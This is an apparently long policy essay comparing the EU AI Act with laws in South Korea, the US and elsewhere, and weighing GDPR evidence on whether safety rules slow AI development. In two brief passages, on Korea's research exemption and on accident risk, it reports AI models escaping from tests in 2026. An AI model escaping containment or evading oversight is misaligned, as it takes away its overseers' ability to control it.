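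They forecast that parts of the Act would probably spread by both routes. They expected companies to apply the high-risk rules worldwide for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but were less confident about credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They thought China was more likely than the US federal government to borrow from the Act, but that the Act might influence the US through California. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* made a more doubtful forecast, that the Act would shape foreign regulation only moderately, apart from the rules for some online platforms.

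### What companies have done

The part of the forecast made with the most confidence is still untested, because the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. A company that already applies these duties worldwide is doing so because it expects them to take effect.

Some companies at least mention the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU:

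2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

That is about 3% of the sample. Roughly 34 companies in this group (35%) are American, and most of them are in information technology. The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

Even these 96 companies may not be following the Act voluntarily. Hajdari's article says they have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company based in Chicago must obey the Act if it sells AI systems in Europe. A citation also reveals little about a company's products. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

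General-purpose models are a better test of whether the EU's rules spread, because the rules for these models already apply and some are hard to confine to Europe. A developer that tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons has tested the same model it sells in Brazil, so other countries benefit at almost no extra cost. Choices about training data are also difficult to reverse for one market. Labels and warnings are easy to switch off outside Europe, so there is less reason to expect them to spread.

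The EU did not necessarily cause the testing. OpenAI described its existing safety work as fitting the Code of Practice, which suggests that it runs one safety programme for all its markets, but it had published a safety framework in 2023, before the Code existed. The best evidence for a Brussels effect would be a test or safeguard that a developer added for the AI Office and then kept for users everywhere, but no such case is publicly known.

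Companies can also separate Europe from other markets by withholding products there. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and firms based in the EU, and Apple held back its new AI features there. Meta complained of unpredictable European regulation and Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, so neither case shows what effect the AI Act had.

### South Korea's partial copy

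South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the closest thing to a second EU AI Act. It applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users and, like the EU's law, regulates AI by use. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the "high-impact" areas, which include hiring, loans, medical devices, school assessment and police use of biometrics. The EU's law also covers all of these. The Korean list has separate entries for drinking water and nuclear materials but none for asylum claims or elections.

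The Korean test for a high-impact system also resembles the European exception for minor tasks. To count as high-impact, a system must be used in a listed area and matter enough to the outcome. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a lawyer's column, contrasts software that corrects typing errors in CVs with software that ranks the applicants. The lawyer warns that an employer cannot easily escape the duties by having a manager approve the ranking unchanged. As in Europe, the company first judges for itself whether its system is high-impact, though it can ask the science ministry to confirm its judgement.

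The operator of a high-impact system must then manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents. Most of these duties resemble those of the Lisbon firm with the applicant-ranking tool. But Korea bans no uses outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025). The EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches of its law.

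Korea also separately requires operators of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the criteria as more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) reports that officials described this duty as a world first. Korea may be the first country to impose such a duty nationally, but the EU's began to apply in August 2025.

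The Korean law looks stricter than the EU's on laboratory work. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* notes that it has no exemption for scientific research or testing before release, the exemption at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's escaped models. However, the law applies to businesses that "provide" AI. The lawyer Kang Ji-won, quoted in 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026), says that a bank could build its own system for judging loans and argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI. A developer using a model only inside its laboratory might try the same argument. Kang wants the government to rule out the bank's interpretation.

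Companies are unsure about simpler matters too. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the duty to tell users about AI and label its output. The government is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act* is scathing about this and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The duties still apply during that time, but companies risk little by ignoring them.

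South Korea's AI Basic Act may move closer to the EU's law. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that members of parliament proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August. One would add the assignment of work, which the EU's employment category already covers, to the high-impact list. Another would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors cite new threats from high-performance models, so they seem to be responding more to those models than to the EU.

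### The other laws, duty by duty

The table compares the duties that matter most for frontier developers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers frontier duties | What the developer must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model rules in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Assess and reduce risk, test, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for model providers |
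| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force; most fines deferred | 10²⁶ operations and other criteria | Assess and reduce risk, report the results to the ministry | About $21,000 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force | None | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
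| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Offering a service to the public | Pass a security assessment and register algorithms, for services that can sway opinion | Set by other laws |

Japan rejected most of the European design. Its 2025 law has no risk tiers, no bans and no reach over foreign companies, and the government can do little more than name firms that misbehave. Brazil's bill, which its Senate passed in December 2024, follows the EU more closely. It grades systems by risk, prohibits some uses and gives people a right to challenge important automated decisions. Canada was drafting a similar law, but its bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended. CEPA found only Brazil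 and Canada working on comparable frameworks. It also found that Peru had passed two laws modeled on the EU's approach, though analysts fear the country lacks the means to enforce them.

California's law resembles the Code of Practice. It requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risk and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU's Act may not cover. Siegmann and Anderljung were right to look to California, but California probably didn't copy European law. Developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and both California and the Code turned that practice into law. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that it is hard to tell a country copying the EU from one responding to the same need.

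China borrowed heavily from Europe for its 2021 privacy law, which gives people GDPR-like protection against companies. But it began regulating recommendation algorithms while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Its generative AI rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values", which no European regulator would accept. A Chinese security assessment and a European model evaluation may share some tests, but passing one does not satisfy the other.

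Even where the duties are alike, the thresholds differ. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples counts as a systemic risk in Europe, but it would need almost three times as much compute to reach the 10²⁶ threshold used in Korea, California and New York. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 also stayed below 10²⁶, so these three laws could leave out frontier models.

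The EU has also tried to spread its approach through negotiation. GPPi found that Commission officials slowed the talks on the Council of Europe convention until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, because they wanted the treaty to follow the Act's approach. Almada and Radu (2024) argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy, and the weak text that the Commission later accepted fits their warning.

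### Washington's alternative

The United States offers the main rival approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It builds on a December 2025 order that seeks to override state AI laws, according to Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*. The federal government therefore opposes rules like California's as well as Europe's.

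Under the June order, officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while the standards institute NIST only advises. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order does not directly mention testing and states no purpose for the access beyond identifying covered models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive because the order also creates a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a later mandatory system could use.

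On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration went beyond voluntary measures and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. By then OpenAI had confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company accepted this temporarily but did not want it to become standard practice.

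Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the OpenAI case as a sign that Anthropic had not been singled out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the opposite suspicion, that the June ban was meant to punish Anthropic for resisting some military uses of Claude. Both could be true, since a government can start with a company it dislikes and then apply the same method to others. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the rules, because the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

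This approach has a clear advantage over the EU's because a government can act directly on laboratories in its own territory. Washington took a frontier model off the market and put it back within 19 days, while the AI Office has yet to announce an order against any model. But companies can't prepare for rules they can't read, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports major uncertainty in the industry. RANE adds that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors abroad.

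The American approach is an even weaker basis for coordination. Other governments cannot copy a secret framework, and the June restriction was aimed at foreigners. A hospital in Seoul or Warsaw that relied on Fable 5 had no say in losing it. Such episodes give other countries a reason to build their own frontier models, which would add competitors to the race. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would not pass stricter laws than the EU. The United States did not pass such a law, but for almost three weeks its decision changed what people abroad could use more than the AI Act had.

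The November 2026 elections could bring more openness. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, so their committees can then summon officials and demand the framework. Writing it into law would be harder, because President Trump can veto a bill and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. A federal law could also replace the state laws, and the result could be better or worse. The elections do not change who negotiates for the United States, and Trump still opposes international regulation.

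### Whether the EU weakened its own example

Critics of the Digital Omnibus say that the EU damaged its case by postponing the high-risk duties just as other countries were deciding whether to copy them. The delay undercut one of Bradford's conditions, regulatory capacity, because the EU had passed the duties before it had the technical standards to explain them. Some governments copy a law only after seeing it work, and the delay means they must wait until at least 2028 for results on hiring or credit.

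It is harder to show that the delay influenced other governments. Japan had already chosen a lighter law, and Korea's grace period began six months before the Omnibus took effect. The Trump administration's hostility also predates the delay. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* traces the backlash in Washington to earlier laws such as the Digital Services Act.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. If she is right, foreign companies should want to comply even where they don't have to, because buyers would see compliance as a sign of quality. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the same of some products. Her argument allows for a short delay, since a badly explained rule would build little trust. But the duties for high-risk systems have not begun, so buyers cannot yet choose a hiring tool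 because it is certified under them, and for these systems her argument is still a prediction.

Trust must also justify the burden that the rules place on the countries that adopt them. Bhatti (2026) objects in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that countries feel compelled to adopt EU rules to keep their access to European customers. A government under that pressure might copy the rules faithfully into law and never enforce them. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, though it had led to few lawsuits even in Europe.

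### Similar laws and rival states

Similar laws can have some of the same effects on companies as a treaty. If Europe, California and Korea all require developers to assess catastrophic risk, a developer gains less by skipping the assessment in any one of them, and its competitors face the same requirement. A developer might also be able to send the same incident report to several regulators. Agreement on thresholds and report formats would make this easier, and officials could reach much of that agreement without a treaty.

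Governments can still change these laws on their own. The EU moved its dates and Korea suspended most of its fines without asking other governments. A state that restricted its AI laboratories because a rival had a similar law would have no warning if the rival stopped enforcing it, and no grounds for complaint.

Military AI is the larger gap. The Korean law exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, as NYCU notes, and so does the EU's. California has no authority over the Pentagon, and China's rules cover services offered to the public. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 discourages restraint by ordering American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Even if every country in the table adopted the AI Act word for word, each army could still build whatever AI it feared the others were building. The spread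 of similar laws can therefore coordinate companies to a degree, but it cannot restrain an arms race between states.

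## Whether safety rules slow AI development

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it will stall the technology. They may mean that investors will spend less, fewer firms will start up, products will come out later, the most capable models will improve more slowly, or people and businesses will take up AI more slowly. Regulation could have some of these effects without the others. A law that halved the number of AI start-ups in Europe might not slow progress in the most capable models, because hardly any start-ups train them. If companies stopped training more capable models, adoption could still grow for years as businesses learned to use the models they already had.

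The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for AI models for only four months. Economists have had much longer to study the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018.

### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect, about a third of available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, with an average combined market share of 3.3%. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total. The paper estimates from this that consumers would eventually lose about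 a third of the value they get from apps.

It is harder to show that the GDPR was the cause, because the economists could not find a comparison group of apps that the law did not affect. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% for developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the law also affected developers outside the EU, or something else was causing apps to disappear everywhere.

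A response from the University of Oxford (2022) blames the loss of Play Store apps on Google, which announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that did not meet newer technical requirements. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, and it lost another half a million by the end of April. These losses made up about 45% of the fall between March and October. Their timing is hard to reconcile with Janßen and colleagues' theory that developers keep weak apps in the store until the law applies. Janßen and colleagues collected data once a quarter, so they could not separate April's losses from June's. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop.

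The finding about new apps is better supported. New apps fell from roughly 200,000 a quarter to 100,000 on both Google's store and Apple's. Google's clean-up cannot explain Apple's figures, although a general slowdown in the app business might. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business, so it may understate the damage.

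### Venture investment after the GDPR

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, studied investment in young technology firms. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in American deals from the change in European ones, so a worldwide boom or slump cancels out. Their early working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used data only up to September 2018 and found a 17.6% fall in weekly deals. The published study runs to April 2019 and puts the fall in monthly deals at 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for firms that depend heavily on data and 30.3% for firms up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months.

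Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation* that any other large shock to Europe after May 2018 would distort many of these studies. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, reduce this problem by also comparing industries that rely more on data with those that rely less, so a shock that hit all European industries equally would cancel out. In the industries that rely more on data, they still find a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds with American investors but no European ones.

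Comparisons with the United States can also count the same money twice. If a fund drops a deal in Berlin and makes one in Boston instead, the gap between Europe and the United States grows by two deals, although the total number of deals worldwide hasn't changed. Investors can avoid a rule by moving their money only if other places don't have the same rule, so it would probably divert less investment if all the major economies adopted it.

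Johnson's review finds that most, but not all, of the research documents harm to firms. The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Some studies also find that companies collected and used less personal data, which was one of the law's aims.

### From a privacy law to an AI law

The GDPR covers almost every firm that handles personal data, and it cut revenue as well as adding costs. Among German app developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. The AI Act mostly adds costs, and its heaviest duties apply to a small share of AI systems. A developer may drop a free app with few users to avoid legal costs, but a frontier model earns too much for its developer to abandon it over compliance work.

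The AI Act could cause more delay than the GDPR in one respect, because some products must pass an assessment before they go on sale. Both laws also use broad terms that firms have to interpret before regulators have explained them. The GDPR is therefore a fair guide to what may happen to small firms that sell high-risk systems, but a poor guide to how frontier developers will behave.

### Estimates of the AI Act's costs

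Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission ordered an estimate of its costs. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated how long staff would need to meet each requirement. The costs ranged from €2,763 for the rules on training data to €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. Together the five requirements came to €29,277:

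29,277 ÷ 170,000 ≈ 17% of the development cost

Firms already do some of this work and get quicker with practice, so the study lowered its estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, or 11%. If a tenth of AI systems were high-risk, the worldwide cost in 2025 would be between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew on the same work for a much higher figure. He argued that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. If only a tenth of systems are high-risk and firms already do some of the work, the average burden on AI spending is much smaller:

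0.17 × 0.10 × 0.64 ≈ 1.1%

Mueller says in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. Mueller classed sectors worth about 35% of the economy as high-risk, but even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the same calculation would give only 3.8%. His total is therefore much too high, although it still appears in the headline of an industry article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

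The lower estimates are also incomplete. They exclude the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and they predate the rules on general-purpose models. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that the study counted only compliance costs, so it missed any effect on prices, consumer trust or market uncertainty.

Later work from industry has not filled these gaps. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) draws on interviews with nine firms, which the trade association itself considers too few to represent the sector. The Parliament Magazine cites a 2025 estimate by the German AI Association that puts compliance costs at €300,000 a year, mostly for certification. These are forecasts, and nobody can measure what firms spend on complying with the high-risk duties until those duties start.

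### Large developers and small firms

Compliance costs per product differ greatly between firms, which average costs don't show. Renda and colleagues estimate that a quality management system costs between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a company with a single product, such as the Lisbon firm with its applicant-ranking tool, the set-up could cost more than developing the product. A company that spread the set-up cost over ten products would pay between €19,300 and €33,000 for each.

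Mueller also warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, apparently adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost. Tech Monitor quotes a reply that this would be a "truly exceptional case", since most affected companies already have quality systems under product-safety law. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a start-up that ranks job applicants. Still, the Lisbon firm should pay less, because the set-up figure includes the conformity assessment of one product, and the firm can carry out its own assessment and scale its quality system to its size.

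Intellera (2022), a consultancy that favours regulating AI, nevertheless warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple small firms. Research on the GDPR supports this concern. Johnson reports that the law harmed smaller firms more than larger ones and that the market for data services became more concentrated.

The duties on systemic risk fall mainly on a few very large developers, which can afford them. If a company with a turnover of €50 billion spent €50 million a year on compliance, that would be 0.1% of its turnover. A start-up training its first frontier model would find the same sum much harder to pay, so the rules could protect the companies already in the lead. Fewer competitors usually means less danger in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but customers would have less choice and might pay more.

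### Products that reached Europe late

European users have waited for several AI products, but most of the well-known delays had other causes than the AI Act.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, in the US and Britain | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, in the US | March 2025 | Data protection |
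| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024, in the US | March 2025 | Competition law, according to Apple |

Italy's data-protection authority also made OpenAI take ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. All of these products were available in the EU before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Companies may have been preparing for the Act when they planned their releases, but data-protection authorities raised specific objections to Bard, ChatGPT and Meta's use of Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to make its products work with competitors' products.

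The AI Office has not publicly blocked or postponed any launch. European customers lost a frontier model most abruptly in June 2026, because of an American order.

Which law caused a delay matters little to a user in Madrid who waits 18 months for an assistant. It matters more to a government deciding which laws to copy, because a country could adopt the AI Act's testing duties without adopting the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. But these delays also show that companies will withhold a product from a market of about 450 million people when they dislike or do not understand its rules. The AI Act could have the same effect if the AI Office enforced it more strictly.

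### The frontier since August 2025

If the EU's rules had stalled the most capable models, progress should have slowed after August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, which makes it a convenient dividing line between the earlier period and the later one:

- September 2024 to August 2025: (150.00 − 136.64) ÷ 329 days × 365 ≈ 14.8 points a year
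- August 2025 to June 2026: (162.48 − 150.00) ÷ 306 days × 365 ≈ 14.9 points a year

The later figure ends with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

There is no visible slowdown, but this does not prove that the rules don't slow development at all. The duties are light, and OpenAI was already doing much of what the Code of Practice requires. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring the duties. A stricter law with penalties from the start might have had a different effect.

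The leading American developers all sell in Europe, so there is also no comparison group to show how fast their models would have improved without the rules. Other factors affect the pace of progress much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A small slowdown from regulation could easily go unnoticed beside a change of that size.

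The index is not precise enough to detect such a slowdown. If the rules had slowed progress by a fifth after August 2025, Fable 5 would have scored about 2.5 points lower, but its score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction.

European developers have fallen further behind, but a lack of funding is a more likely cause than the AI Act. On Epoch AI's list, France's Mistral was 2.5 points behind the best model in July 2024, 11.7 points behind in May 2025 and 19.2 points behind in April 2026. The gap was already widening quickly before the Act's duties began, and OpenAI and Anthropic must follow the same rules when they sell in Europe. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* identifies a shortage of late-stage funding in Europe, which would hurt a company that needs to buy large amounts of computing power.

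### Trust, certainty and adoption

Rules could speed up adoption if they made buyers more confident, but the evidence for this is indirect. Johnson cites a study by Ferracane and colleagues on the EU's adequacy decisions, which allow personal data to flow freely to countries that protect it well enough. These decisions were associated with a 6% to 14% rise in digital trade. The result mostly reflects two arrangements with the United States, from 2000 and 2016, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down the second in 2020. Trade may also have grown because companies knew their transfers were legal, whether or not customers trusted those companies more.

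Unclear rules seem to do harm of their own. INFORMS lists uncertainty about how to comply as one possible reason venture investors held back after the GDPR. That would fit the larger fall in investment in the first six months, before firms had learned what regulators expected. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* recommends more precise duties and consistent procedures, and distinguishes this from deregulation. By that standard, the Digital Omnibus had mixed effects. It gave the standards bodies time to explain the high-risk duties, but firms that had prepared for August 2026 had to change their plans.

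Nobody has yet shown that the AI Act makes anyone adopt AI sooner. After December 2027, researchers could compare how quickly employers in Europe and elsewhere buy similar hiring tools, although differences in labour law would complicate the comparison.

### When delay is the purpose

Some agreements would deliberately slow development. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have failed if states adopted it and the capability index still rose by 14 points a year. Its supporters therefore have to show that the time gained is worth the benefits lost or delayed.

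The benefits delayed by safety rules could be large. If an AI system for diagnosing disease would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, six months of additional testing would result in 500 deaths that the system could have prevented. Officials may be too cautious because nobody could identify those 500 people, whereas the victims of a faulty system can sue. Slowing progress on the most advanced models could do more harm. A model that halved the time needed to develop a drug would help patients with many diseases, but if development were halted for several decades, it would come too late for many people who are ill now.

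Supporters of safety rules reply that a serious accident could halt progress for longer than the rules would. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. Suppose a rule delays AI by *d* years but lowers by *p* the probability of an accident that would halt it for *H* years. On average, the rule saves time if:

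p × H > d

A rule that delayed development by three months would save time on average if it lowered the chance of a ten-year halt by more than 2.5 percentage points. Rules such as outside testing and incident reporting seem able to do that, but nobody can measure that probability, and an accident might not stop a race. After an AI agent escaped from a test in September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models only temporarily. Governments that feared a rival might resume just as quickly after a worse incident.

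This argument works for short delays but not for long ones. A 20-year halt could save time only by preventing an accident that would stop development for more than 20 years. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the danger of human extinction, which would also end all later progress. Their treaty would let people keep using existing models, so how much people would give up depends partly on how many of AI's benefits those models can already provide. People would give up less under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty if most models passed its tests.
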